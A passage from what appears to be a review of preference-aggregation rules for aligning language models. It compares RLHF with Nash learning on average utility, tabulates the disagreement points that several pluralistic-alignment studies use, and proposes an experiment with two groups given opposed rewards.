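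For large β, Nash learning can fall short of the best average by a factor of about β/2, which matches this limit. For RLHF, the factor is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original, as they usually do. Someone who wants high average utility therefore has a good reason to prefer Nash learning to RLHF. This result can't support Nash bargaining over adding utilities, because average utility is the standard of comparison.

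### Which disagreement points the studies used

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback that designers of learning systems must specify but usually leave implicit. The studies above mostly leave it implicit too.

| Study | What it compares or maximises | Disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| *Intuitions of Compromise* | Product, sum, maximin and a sum with an inequality penalty | 1 in the description, 0 in the formula |
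| Stastny and colleagues | Sum and an inequality-averse rule | Failure to coordinate, worth (0, 0) in the game described |
| *MaxMin-RLHF* | Maximin and a single reward | None |
| *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* | Product, sum and maximin | Zero, after adding a constant to every reward |
| *GTAlign* | Product for a user and a model | Zero on both scores |
| Ding and colleagues | Average accuracy and a rule favouring some people | None, but adds 0.5 to every utility |
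| Gölz and colleagues | RLHF and Nash learning, judged by average utility | None |

*MaxMin-RLHF* also penalises the model for differing from the original. That penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't measure how much each group gains or loses.

None of these studies trains a model for directly opposed groups and measures their gains over a real fallback. An experiment could give two groups opposite rewards on some prompts and the same rewards on the rest, then train the same model under each rule. Developers could measure gains over the original model in one version and over each group's worst answers in another.

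If the shared prompts benefit everyone equally and the groups are the same size, the product should leave the average result on the disputed prompts unchanged in the first version and give both groups equal gains over their worst answers in the second. Unequal groups would show whether the product protects a minority in a real model as it does in theory, and how much the majority loses. The shared prompts also matter, because a rule that handles the dispute well could still miss improvements that both groups want.
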